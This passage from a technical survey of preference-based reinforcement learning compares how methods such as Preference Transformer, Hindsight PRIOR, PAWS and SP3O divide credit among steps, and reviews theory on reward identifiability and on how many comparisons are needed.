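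Assmus and colleagues note that direct preference optimization extends to sequences of decisions only if actions have no random effects. Suppose the robot with the unreliable door makes the same choices on two trips, but the door is open on one and shut on the other. The probabilities of its choices are identical, so the formula predicts that a judge is equally likely to prefer either trip. A judge who compares total rewards will prefer the trip with the open door, while one who compares regret will see no difference. The formula of contrastive preference learning therefore remains correct for the judge who compares regret, even when the door is random, but it would be wrong for judges who favor lucky outcomes. The one study that tested this with people, using random tunnels and ten participants in each group, was too small to establish how common such judges are.

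## Credit for single steps or for whole segments

Summed reward and regret both score a clip by adding up one number per step. A judge's answer therefore gives evidence only about the totals, and many sets of step values fit it equally well. Some recent methods use a neural network to estimate which steps mattered. Others apply the total to every action in the clip.

### Five steps, one total

Suppose a robot makes five moves in each of two clips. Every move in the preferred clip is optimal, so all five advantages are 0. In the rejected clip, the third move is a wrong turn that costs four steps, and the other moves are optimal. The totals are 0 and −4, so the regret model gives the judge's answer a probability of 98 per cent. Every row of this table leads to the same prediction:

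| Values for the rejected clip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Equal shares | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −4 |
| All on the last step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Scattered | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −5 | −4 |

A learner that only has to rank these two clips can use any row. The trouble starts when it uses the values to improve the policy. One standard way is to imitate recorded actions and give each a weight of exp(value/λ), so that better actions count for more. With λ = 2, the actions in the rejected clip get these weights:

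| Values | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Weight for every step, if based on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Equal shares | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| All on the last step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Scattered | 2.72 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.65 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

With the correct values, the robot imitates the four good moves and mostly ignores the wrong turn. If the model assigns all the blame to the last step, the robot imitates the wrong turn at full weight and discards a good move. Weighting every move by the total avoids this error, because the total is the same in every row, but it discards the good moves along with the bad one.

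Comparisons of other clips can rule out some of the rows, as they did for the three junctions in Novoseller and colleagues' regression. Taranovic and colleagues argue that they often fail to do this in practice. The model is trained only to get the totals of whole segments right, but the policy update relies on its values for single steps.

### Attention trained on the judge's answers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, try to learn which steps count. A *transformer* is a neural network that processes a sequence by taking weighted averages over its positions. The weights, called *attention*, are positive and add up to 1. Preference Transformer gives a clip of H steps the score

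w₁r̂₁ + w₂r̂₂ + … + w_H r̂_H

The reward r̂ₜ depends on the clip up to step t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip. The weighted sum of these rewards replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model.

Because the reward depends on history, the security robot could be rewarded for entering the west wing only if it has already visited the east wing. Kim and colleagues used 300 human answers to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip in a single jump, which requires the reward to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed. A robot trained with an ordinary reward model failed to learn the double backflip.

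With these weights, training changes the reward of step t by (1 − P)·wₜ, whereas with a plain sum it changes the reward of every step by 1 − P. If the wrong turn has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps have 0.05 each, the reward of the wrong turn changes sixteen times as much as that of any other step.

Kim and colleagues assume that a high weight marks a moment that the judge's verdict depended on. They cite Daniel Kahneman's work on the strong effect of remarkable moments on people's evaluations, and an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer and moved their eyes more at important points. In two example clips of a robot in a maze, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The assumption is plausible, but nobody asked the judges which moments decided their answers.

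The weights also add an ambiguity, since the score depends only on the product of each weight and its reward. A weight of 0.8 with a reward of −5 contributes −4, and so does a weight of 0.4 with a reward of −10. This matters because Kim and colleagues train the policy on the rewards alone, leaving the use of the weights in policy learning to future work.

They tested the method on twelve simulated tasks in which the learner had only a fixed set of recorded runs. The researchers themselves judged between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task. They also trained on computed answers from a program that added up the true rewards. Every reward model fed the same algorithm, implicit Q-learning. The arm scores are success rates, and the others use a scale on which an expert gets 100:

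| Tasks (four of each) | Judge | Plain reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| | Program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| | Program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| | Program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | |

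The LSTM is an older kind of network for sequences, and its reward also depends on history, but every step has the same weight. Because it differs from the transformer in other ways too, comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Later tests make the advantage look smaller. In *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), Hejna and Sadigh trained a plain reward model on the same human answers for the hopping, walking and arm tasks. They tuned it carefully and also trained it on shorter pieces of each clip. The plain model beat Preference Transformer's published scores on five of the eight tasks. It averaged 87.8 against 83.7 for hopping and walking, and 79.7 against 74.7 for the arm.

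They did not test the four mazes, where the gap had been widest, but *Uni-RLHF* (2024) did. Its answers came from about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics. With implicit Q-learning, a plain reward model averaged 51.7 on those mazes and a similar transformer 51.1. The plain model in the original experiment scored only 20.2, probably more because of its training or the particular answers than because the task needed an attention mechanism.

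In *Uni-RLHF*, the transformer did better with two other policy-learning algorithms, averaging higher than the plain model in all three groups of tasks. With one of these algorithms, it scored 71.8 on walking and running tasks, against 51.9 for the plain model. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Preference Transformer beat a plain model on one of three robot-arm tasks and lost on the other two. Its benefit therefore seems to depend on the task and on the algorithm that uses the reward.

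### Attention trained to predict the next state

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, take attention from a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far and never uses the judge's answers. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting what comes next also summarise the clip, and that a person judging the clip attends to the same steps. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, their world model's attention during a jump fell on the point of take-off.

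Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a second goal to the training of an ordinary reward model:

1. The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip, and the learner adds these up to get the predicted return Ĝ.
2. The world model processes the clip, and the learner averages its attention to each step over the network's layers. Call the result αₜ.
3. Each step gets the target αₜ·Ĝ.
4. Training lowers the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for the squared distance between the predicted rewards and their targets.

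Suppose the predicted return of the rejected five-step clip is −4, and 60 per cent of the attention falls on the wrong turn and 10 per cent on each other step. The targets are then −2.4 for the wrong turn and −0.4 for each other step, which is closer to the truth than equal shares. If the attention fell mostly on the last step, the same procedure would move the rewards in the wrong direction.

It also cannot penalise some steps in a clip and reward others, because attention is never negative and so every target has the same sign as the total. If a robot makes a bad mistake and then recovers well, the targets for the mistake and the recovery cannot have opposite signs. Any correction has to come from the judge's answers about other clips.

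Verma and Metcalf added their method to PEBBLE and tested it on six tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on three walking and running tasks. The scores compare each learner with one trained on the true reward, averaged over the course of training, so faster learning also raises them:

| Method | Robot arm | Walking and running |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 |
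| Three other extensions of PEBBLE | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.49 to 0.55 |
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Verma and Metcalf also replaced the attention weights with equal ones, so that every step's target was the average predicted reward. This did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, which suggests that most of the gain came from the uneven weights. When they made the penalty so large that it overwhelmed the judge's answers, the robot learned nothing useful. Attention can help divide a return among the steps, but it can't determine whether the return should be high or low.

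The judge in all these tests was a program that added up the true rewards. It weighted every step equally, so the gain cannot have come from identifying steps that counted more in its judgments. A reward concentrated on a few informative steps may be easier to learn from. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the steps that are important in a world model may not be the ones that matter to a person.

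### One weight for every action in a segment

PAWS learns an advantage for each step, adds these up over a segment τ, and uses only the total A(τ) to improve the policy. It does this in two stages. In the first, it reweights the recorded segments to make their average advantage as high as possible while keeping the relative entropy from the original data below a limit ε. This limit, called a *trust region*, works like the one in Wirth and colleagues' 2016 algorithm but applies to segments instead of single actions. The solution gives each segment the weight

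exp(A(τ)/λ)

where λ grows as the limit gets tighter. In the second stage, the policy learns to imitate the reweighted data by maximising

Σ exp(A(τ)/λ) · Σ ln π(a|s)

The outer sum runs over the segments and the inner one over the steps in each. Every action in a segment gets the same weight, and the learner doesn't need to produce new runs.

Equal weights within a segment look crude, but they can still lead to the right choices. Return to the delivery robot, where A's corridor saves three steps at J2 and one at J3. With λ = 1, the four possible combinations get these weights:

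| Corridor at J2 | Corridor at J3 | Total advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 1 |
| A | B | −1 | 0.37 |
| B | A | −3 | 0.05 |
| B | B | −4 | 0.02 |

If all four are equally common in the data, the policy takes A's corridor 95 per cent of the time at J2 and 73 per cent at J3. Weights based on the correct advantage of each step would give the same result, because the effects of the other choices average out when good and bad choices occur in every combination.

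The result is different if the turns at the two junctions are correlated. Suppose 45 per cent of the segments combine A's corridor at J2 with B's at J3, another 45 per cent combine B's at J2 with A's at J3, and the other two combinations make up 5 per cent each. The policy then takes A's corridor at J3 only 30 per cent of the time, because most of the good segments contain the wrong turn there. Correct step weights would still give 73 per cent. A learner could in principle find those weights by using the rare combinations to distinguish the effects of the two junctions, but it would need enough comparisons that included those combinations.

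The choice of λ decides how selective the policy is. To make this setting easier to understand, Taranovic and colleagues specify an *effective sample size*:

n = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of a segment. The four weights in the table give an effective sample size of 1.8 out of 4. Setting λ = 5 would make the weights more even and raise the effective sample size to 3.7. In tests on three tasks with 500 preferences, the policy did best when the effective sample size was 10 per cent of the data. With 50 preferences, a larger share worked better, since 10 per cent left too few examples to imitate.

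### What PAWS gained

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten Meta-World tasks. They recorded 64-step segments from four versions of a policy, from poor to nearly perfect, and used the best version to compute the preferences. The average success rates were:

| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
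| Inverse preference learning | 46% | 60% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS, transformer | 52% | 78% |
| PAWS, simple network | 51% | 78% |
| PAWS with step weights, transformer | 44% | 63% |
| PAWS with step weights, simple network | 40% | 67% |

With 50 preferences, PAWS's lead over Preference Transformer is too small to mean much. With 500, the lead is more convincing, since both versions of PAWS did better than Preference Transformer on nine of the ten tasks. On four walking and running tasks, the better version of PAWS had a higher average return than every other method with both 50 and 500 preferences.

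The last two rows are the most informative because their methods use the same kind of advantage model as PAWS but weight each action by its own predicted advantage. This lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 percentage points, and with 50 preferences the results were worse than plain imitation. Whether the advantage model was a transformer or a simple network made little difference, so the gain came from using totals and not from a better model of the steps.

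Two further tests support this explanation. When Taranovic and colleagues varied segment length, step weights did much worse as soon as segments had more than one step, and most of the decline occurred by about 16 steps. Segment weights were much more stable. They also trained one advantage model on 64-step segments, then cut the segments into shorter pieces for the policy update. The success rate fell from 78 per cent with all 64 steps to 76 with 32, 70 with 16 and 64 with 8.

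But PAWS does not solve the credit problem. Taranovic and colleagues measured how closely each learned policy's ranking of the actions within a segment matched the best policy's ranking. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights. On a lever-pulling task, the correlation with segment weights was −0.26, lower than with step weights.

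### Learning from segments of the current policy

SP3O also applies one judgement to every action in a segment, but it collects new segments as the policy changes. It has no reward model or advantage model. One round, as Assmus and colleagues describe it, goes as follows:

1. Produce several runs with the current policy, now called the reference policy, and cut them into segments of L steps.
2. Pair the segments at random. They can start in different states.
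3. Ask for several judgements of each pair. If a share p prefers the first segment, estimate the difference in return with Zhang and Ying's formula, D = ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Make several updates to the policy using these differences, then start again with the new policy.

If 37 out of 50 answers favour the first segment, D is about 1.05, and the first update pushes up the probability of every action in that segment in proportion to D. Assmus and colleagues also use each pair in reverse order with the sign of D changed, which pushes down the probability of every action in the second segment.

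After that update, the policy differs from the one that produced the segments, so the stored differences need a correction. For each step, SP3O divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, then multiplies these *importance ratios* over the whole segment. If each of five actions has become 10 per cent more likely, the product is 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. For 50 actions it would be about 117, and a few segments could dominate the update. SP3O limits this by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion (20 per cent in the robot tests).

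A good action in a bad segment loses probability at first, but it can recover in later rounds if it appears in better segments. SP3O therefore depends on averaging over many segments, like Monte Carlo estimation. PAWS can average only over the combinations already in its data.

### How long a segment should be

In SP3O's preference model, the judge considers the rewards in the segment and forecasts how the current policy would continue. Short segments depend heavily on that forecast. Long ones depend on it less, but the judge can compare fewer of them in the same time. Assmus and colleagues express this as a bound on the error in estimating how good a policy is:

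error ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

N is the number of steps the judge watches, ν is the largest possible error in the forecast, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Increasing L from 5 to 50 makes the first term 3.2 times as large. With γ = 0.99, the same increase reduces the second term from 0.96ν to 0.61ν. The best segment should be longer when the judge can watch more steps. Assmus and colleagues found this pattern when they varied N for a simulated running robot.

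The shortest possible segment is a single action, and the judge has to predict all of its consequences. Shortening the segments thus moves the credit problem from the learner to the judge.

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against three other methods without a reward model. On every robot, at least one of SP3O's segment lengths (5, 20 or 50 steps) gave the best result for the longest runs. The other methods compared complete runs, and most did worse as the runs got longer.

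The judge watched the same number of steps for SP3O and two of the other methods but did not give the same number of judgements. The third other method, Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order method, had fewer steps and fewer judgements. For runs of 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of complete runs contain as many steps as 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. Each pair received 50 computed answers, so SP3O used 112,500 answers in each of its 100 rounds. No human judge could provide that many, and Assmus and colleagues say that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. The extra judgements are a real advantage of short segments if most of the judge's effort goes into viewing, but if each answer takes a fixed effort, the comparison favours SP3O.

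They also used SP3O to make GPT-J 6B, a language model from 2021, produce less toxic text. The segments were sentences, and another program scored their toxicity. SP3O did better than an online version of direct preference optimization and about as well as P3O, a related method that compares complete responses. With longer responses, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two became slower. Toxicity suits this approach because a program can usually recognise a toxic sentence without seeing the rest of the response, whereas finding the sentence that made an argument fail would be harder.

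Other work on language models also assigns credit to units between a single word and a complete response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, describes a method called SCAR that divides a response into segments and gives each its *Shapley value*, the average amount the segment adds to the score over all possible orders of adding the segments. If the security robot earns 1 point for visiting both wings and 0 otherwise, whichever visit comes second adds the whole point, so each visit gets half. A stop in the lobby gets nothing. The credits always add up to the total, but calculating them requires scores for incomplete responses. Ten segments also have 3.6 million possible orders, so SCAR uses a sample.

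### Comparing the two answers on equal terms

Taranovic and colleagues' comparison of segment weights with step weights is the closest to a fair test, since the rest of the method stayed the same. It shows that the step values of an ordinary advantage model are a poor guide for the policy. Better step values might still work, since the comparison didn't include models with attention weights in their scores or targets like Hindsight PRIOR's.

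The data also favoured segment weights. Each segment came from a single policy, so its actions were usually of similar quality and one weight suited them all. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this is realistic for recordings of human operators with different levels of skill. They expect single-action weights to do better when action quality varies independently from step to step, and they list segments that mix good and bad actions as a weakness of PAWS. A skilled driver who makes one serious mistake would produce such a segment.

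Their comparison with Preference Transformer used the same data and preferences, but the two methods differ in both how they learn a policy and how they divide credit. Their experiments left out Hindsight PRIOR because that method needs new runs during training. Assmus and colleagues did not test SP3O against PAWS or either of the attention methods.

Human evidence is thinner still. Apart from Kim and colleagues' own answers and the crowd workers in *Uni-RLHF*, it consists of a small test of PAWS with ten people who had not written the paper. Each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of two tasks:

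| Task | Plain imitation | Preference Transformer | PAWS, transformer | PAWS, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 45% | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Open a door | 74% | 77% | 82% | 86% |

Neither version of PAWS was significantly better than Preference Transformer at pressing the button. The version with the simple network was significantly better at opening the door, but only under the less strict of two corrections for multiple comparisons.

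Computed answers are a poor substitute for human ones here because the programs in the robot tests added up the steps with equal weight, giving no extra weight to remarkable moments. Kim and colleagues also found that their own answers often differed from the program's. In one maze example, the program selected the robot that was closer to the goal, although that robot had fallen on its back.

A better test would give the same human answers to several learners that differ only in whether they divide credit by plain step values, attention-based step values or segment totals. All would learn a policy through the same weighted imitation. Half of the segments would each come from a single policy, and the other half would switch between a good policy and a bad one partway through. After each answer, the judges would mark the moments that decided it, and the researchers would keep these marks out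 of training. *Uni-RLHF* already includes a tool for marking key steps in a run.

Step weights should help most on the mixed segments. If segment totals still led to better policies there, the step values would be too unreliable to use even where they matter most. If attention-based values led to the best policies but the attention didn't match the judges' marks, the method would be useful for a different reason than its designers proposed.

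## What comparisons can determine and how many are needed

Some limits apply to every learner, however it divides credit. Two different rewards can lead to exactly the same preferences, in which case no number of comparisons will distinguish them. Even when comparisons could identify the reward, a judge may have to make far too many of them. Nearly all the proven results on these two problems assume that the judge follows a known formula.

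### Rewards that no comparison can separate

Suppose a learner adds a constant c to the reward of every step. A segment of L steps then gains cL, so the difference between two segments changes by

c · (L₁ − L₂)

Adding a constant to every reward changes the returns of two segments of equal length by the same amount, with or without discounting. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so it stays the same.

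If every episode lasts H steps, the constant adds cH to every policy's total, and the best policy stays the best. But if the policy affects the length of the episode, longer episodes gain more, which can change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is −1 per step and c is 2. Each step is then worth +1, so the total for route A changes from −10 to +10 and the total for route B from −14 to +14. The robot would now choose the slower route. A comparison of the two complete routes would reveal the error.

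The other change uses a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for every state. It replaces each reward with

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Along a segment, the potential that one step adds cancels against the potential that the next step subtracts. The total gain is

γᴸ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

Two segments of equal length gain the same amount if they share their first and last states. Complete trajectories from the same start also gain the same amount, whatever their lengths, if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end. Such a change therefore can't alter the best policy, as Ng and colleagues showed in 1999. A nonzero potential at the end can change it. If the robot can finish in the mail room or the lobby, a potential of 20 in the lobby works as a bonus for finishing there.

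| Change to the reward | Comparisons of equal-length clips | Comparisons of complete routes from one start | Best policy when episode lengths vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added to every step | Stay the same | Change if the lengths differ | Can change |
| Potential that is zero at the end | Can change, unless the clips share both endpoints | Stay the same | Stays the same |

The second row is relevant to the dispute between reward and regret. In a task without randomness, take the optimal state value V* as the potential. The new reward is then r + γV*(next state) − V*(state), which is the optimal advantage. The totals for the two routes change from −10 and −14 to 0 and −4, but A still leads by 4. A learner that sees only comparisons of complete routes from J1 cannot tell which set of numbers the judge is using, but it doesn't need to know this just to find the best route.

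Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward up to two kinds of change, if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with returns as scores. The first is shaping by a potential that has the same value in every starting state, and the second is any change to the reward for transitions that the agent can never reach.

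When the pieces can be any length, comparisons determine more, namely the reward of every possible transition. This result relies on some unusual comparisons, such as a single step against an empty piece. The empty piece has a score of zero, so comparing it with one step fixes the constant. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when the length of the pieces is restricted, as it usually is in practice. If all the pieces have the same length, the derivation above shows that at least the constant remains undetermined.

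They also proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity when each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. For example, complete routes can reveal a constant, while short clips can reveal a potential.

The remaining ambiguity can become harmful when the floor plan changes. Suppose the learner has stored a penalty of 3 for turning into B's corridor at J2, and then builders open a door that makes this corridor the quicker one. The learner still applies the penalty, even though it reflected only the old floor plan. A robot that had learned a reward of −1 per step could plan again and find the new route.

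Comparisons from a judge who never errs determine less than comparisons from one who errs in a predictable way, because perfect answers reveal only an order. In the earlier example, the corridor with the unreliable door takes 10 steps nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise, while the other corridor always takes 11. A perfect judge ranks the trips, from best to worst, as 10, 11 and 100 steps. That order fits a score of −1 per step, which makes the reliable corridor better on average (−11 against −19). It also fits scores of 0, −1 and −2 for the three trips, which make the unreliable corridor better (−0.2 against −1). Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that perfect comparisons can leave the best policy impossible to identify.

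### Learning while asking questions

Guarantees on learning speed usually limit the total shortfall, which is how much worse the learner's runs are than the best policy's, added up over T rounds. Theorists call this total "regret" too, but it covers all of training instead of one segment. If the total grows in proportion to √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

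In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) proved such a guarantee for comparisons of complete trajectories. They assumed the Bradley–Terry model and a score that is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory. These features don't have to be sums of per-step values. For example, one feature for the security robot could be 1 if it has visited both wings and 0 otherwise, which would capture the preference that an ordinary sum of step rewards can't represent.

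If the learner knows where each action leads, its total shortfall grows roughly as

κ · d · √T

apart from logarithms and constants for the size of the features and weights. The factor κ is 1 divided by the lowest slope of the logistic curve over the range of possible scores. For scores up to x, it equals eˣ + e⁻ˣ + 2, which is about 57 for x = 4 and about 22,000 for x = 10. At that end of the curve, the judge's answers hardly change with the size of the lead, so it takes many of them to measure it.

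In each round, the algorithm sets aside every policy that some other policy clearly beats on the evidence so far. From the rest, it picks the two policies whose difference is most uncertain and has the judge compare a run of each. Searching through the policies is hard because the score can depend on the whole run, so the best choice at a junction may depend on how the robot got there. With two choices at each of ten junctions, there are 1,024 policies that consider only the current junction, but 2¹⁰²³ that also consider the earlier choices. Nobody could therefore run the algorithm on a task of realistic size, but it does prove that the answers contain enough information. Dueling posterior sampling only has to plan for two guessed rewards at a time, but it requires rewards that add up over steps.

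When the learner must also discover which states its actions lead to, the guarantee still grows with √T but also includes terms for the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run.

Wang and colleagues asked whether preferences need special algorithms at all. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

1. The algorithm produces a run and requests its reward.
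2. The interface looks at all the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. If they nearly agree on how much better this run is than a fixed reference run, it returns that number without asking the judge.
3. Otherwise, the judge compares the run with the reference run m times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in score, returns it, and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

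If a standard reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more runs with rewards learned from comparisons than with the true rewards. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward function is and doesn't grow with the number of runs.

For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per run, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of

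H³SA/ε² runs and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons

where α is the lowest slope of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. Doubling the number of states doubles the runs but quadruples the comparisons. This version is efficient to compute. However, its judge compares the immediate rewards of single steps, so there is no credit to divide.

Wang and colleagues also cover comparisons of complete trajectories, but the learner must then search for the most favourable combination of policy, reward and transition model that fits the data, which is impractical beyond small problems. The slope α also becomes tiny, shrinking roughly as e⁻ᴴ if scores range from 0 to H and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. Their conclusion that preferences require little extra data is therefore much better supported for the number of runs than for the number of questions.

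The interface also relies on the judge answering independently each time they see the same pair. A person who compared two runs a minute ago will probably repeat their answer. Under a standard model, one ranking of K runs provides about K/2 independent comparisons, but Wang and colleagues think a person shown many copies of the same two runs is unlikely to rank each pair independently.

### Learning from a fixed set of answers

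A learner that cannot collect new data depends on what its existing data contain. Data that include every action the best policy would take can be enough for learning from ordinary rewards, but not for learning from preferences between trajectories.

Suppose the robot's data contain two kinds of run. One takes A's corridor at J2 and B's at J3, and the other takes B's at J2 and A's at J3. The judge prefers each kind half the time. This would happen whether A's corridors saved one step at each junction or wasted one. The robot should take A's corridor at both junctions in the first case and B's at both in the second. Although every corridor appears in half of the runs, the robot could not tell which case is true from any number of these comparisons. It could tell almost immediately if it received rewards for single steps.

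Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. They considered tasks in which the best policy takes each action in each state at most C times as often as the data do. For any C above 1 and any run of at least two steps, there are such tasks in which every learner's shortfall stays above a fixed level, however many comparisons it has.

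When the score can be any function of the run, the data must cover whole runs, which is much harder than covering individual choices. If each run takes one of two corridors at random at each of ten junctions, the right corridor appears in half the runs at every junction, but only one run in 1,024 gets all ten right. If the score is known to be a sum over junctions, random data work well, because good and bad choices occur in every combination.

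With adequate coverage, the method of Zhan and colleagues needs a number of comparisons on the order of

C² · κ² · (complexity of the reward functions) / ε²

Here C measures how poorly the data cover the target policy, and κ again comes from the flattest part of the preference curve. The curve can be logistic or another increasing function, but the learner must know it. The score may depend on the whole run.

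The method keeps every reward function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and looks for the policy that does best under whichever of them is least favourable to it. In the example above, this counts against taking A's corridor twice, because one of the two remaining reward functions makes that the worst route. Finding this policy is computationally hard in general, but Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical substitute that replaces the limit on reward functions with a penalty.

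When Christiano and colleagues collected all their answers before training, their method failed on Pong. This is consistent with the need for coverage, since the early clips presumably contained little winning play.

Comparisons of actions place a much weaker requirement on the data. If the judge compares two actions in the same state by their optimal action values, the learner can fit the optimal advantage directly and take the highest-scoring action in each state. This is easy to run because it requires no planning. Zhan and colleagues proved that the data only have to cover the states that the best policy visits and the actions available there, provided that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. The number of comparisons needed depends on the largest advantage instead of the largest return. For the delivery robot, the largest saving at a junction is 3 steps, so κ is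 about 22, whereas the returns of complete runs can differ by much more. But the guarantee requires a judge who knows how the best possible robot would continue from every junction.

### Verdicts on shorter segments

Cutting a run into shorter segments gives the learner more information about where things went well or badly. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses how much this helps when a judge rates each segment on its own instead of comparing two. With *binary feedback*, the judge gives a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. With *sum feedback*, the judge reports that total with some noise.

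For binary feedback, short segments are a great advantage. Suppose a run has H steps in m equal segments, and no reward is larger than r_max in size. Du and colleagues proved that for some tasks, every learner's total shortfall over K runs grows almost as fast as

e^(H·r_max/(2m)) · √(mK)

The reason is again the flat part of the logistic curve. A segment with a total of 9 gets a thumbs up 99.988 per cent of the time, and one with a total of 10 gets it 99.995 per cent of the time. For totals of 0 and 1, the figures are 50 and 73 per cent. The next table gives the part of the formula that depends on m, for runs of 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.5:

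| Segments per run | Steps per segment | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 332 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 50 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 13 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first few cuts. More segments also mean more answers per run, but even with a fixed number of answers, using about 25 segments of four steps each is better under the formula than judging the whole run at once.

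The proof behind the top row applies only after enough runs. With one segment per run, the settings of the paper's own experiment would require more than 10²¹ runs, but the experiment had only 30,000, on a task with nine states and five actions. Even so, the shortfall fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. The algorithm for binary feedback is practical for small tasks. It fits the rewards to the answers, adds random noise to encourage exploration, and plans as if the result were the true reward.

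For sum feedback, the number of segments hardly matters. Suppose each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the judge's report. A single total for 100 steps then has an error of about 10. Totals for ten equal segments each have an error of about 3.2, but their sum again has an error of about 10. A policy's quality is its expected total, so dividing the trajectory into segments doesn't make that quality easier to estimate. If every report had the same error however many steps it covered, a single total would be more accurate than the sum of ten. Du and colleagues don't treat that case, although it may describe some human graders better.

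Their upper and lower limits for sum feedback differ by a factor of √(SA), so the number of segments could still matter by up to that factor. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, closed this gap for tasks in which d known features determine both the rewards and the transitions. Both limits are d√(HK) up to logarithmic factors, and neither depends on m. When the learner knows where its actions lead, the algorithms that achieve these rates for sum feedback are mainly of theoretical interest, and Du and colleagues could test theirs only on a task with three states.

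The theoretical result for sums suggests that totals for whole runs contain nearly as much useful information as step rewards, if the learner combines all its runs in one regression. EPMC could not do this, which may help explain SARSA's lead over it.

Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each run into segments for binary feedback. Their analysis favours segments of equal length, because the difficulty of learning from a segment rises exponentially with its length. If the largest reward per step is 0.5, the difficulty factors of two 10-step segments add up to about 300, while those of a 2-step and an 18-step segment add up to about 8,100. The calculation assumes that any step might carry the largest reward. It also leaves out how easy a segment is to judge, and a person may well find a complete overtaking manoeuvre easier to rate than two halves of it.

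None of these theorems covers comparisons of two segments. The flat part of the curve should be less of a problem for these comparisons, since two long segments with totals of 9 and 10 differ by only 1, so the judge prefers the better one 73 per cent of the time. It is still a problem when one segment is far better than the other, as is often the case early in training.

Assmus and colleagues proved that comparing pairs of segments pushes the policy in the same direction as comparing complete runs, apart from a constant factor, if the judge correctly forecasts how the current policy would continue. SP3O is practical to run, but the theorem doesn't show how many human answers it needs.

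### Imperfect experts and new tasks

The results so far treat all answers as equally reliable. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis (Agnihotri, 2025), includes the expert's competence in the model. The learner starts with a stored set of trajectory comparisons from an imperfect expert and uses them to form a probability distribution over the rewards and where each action leads. It then gathers more data by drawing guesses from this distribution and acting on them.

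The guarantee concerns *simple regret*, the shortfall of the policy the learner finally recommends, so it suits a designer who doesn't mind bad runs during training. Agnihotri proved limits on the average simple regret over tasks drawn from the learner's starting distribution, so the limits depend on that distribution being appropriate. The thesis also develops a practical approximation of the method and tests it with flawed experts and with wrong assumptions about their competence.

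An example shows why the second test matters. Suppose two rewards are equally likely at first, and three answers in a row favour the first. If the expert is right 60 per cent of the time, the first reward has a probability of 77 per cent after those answers. If the learner wrongly believes that the expert is right 90 per cent of the time, it calculates 99.9 per cent and has little reason to ask again.

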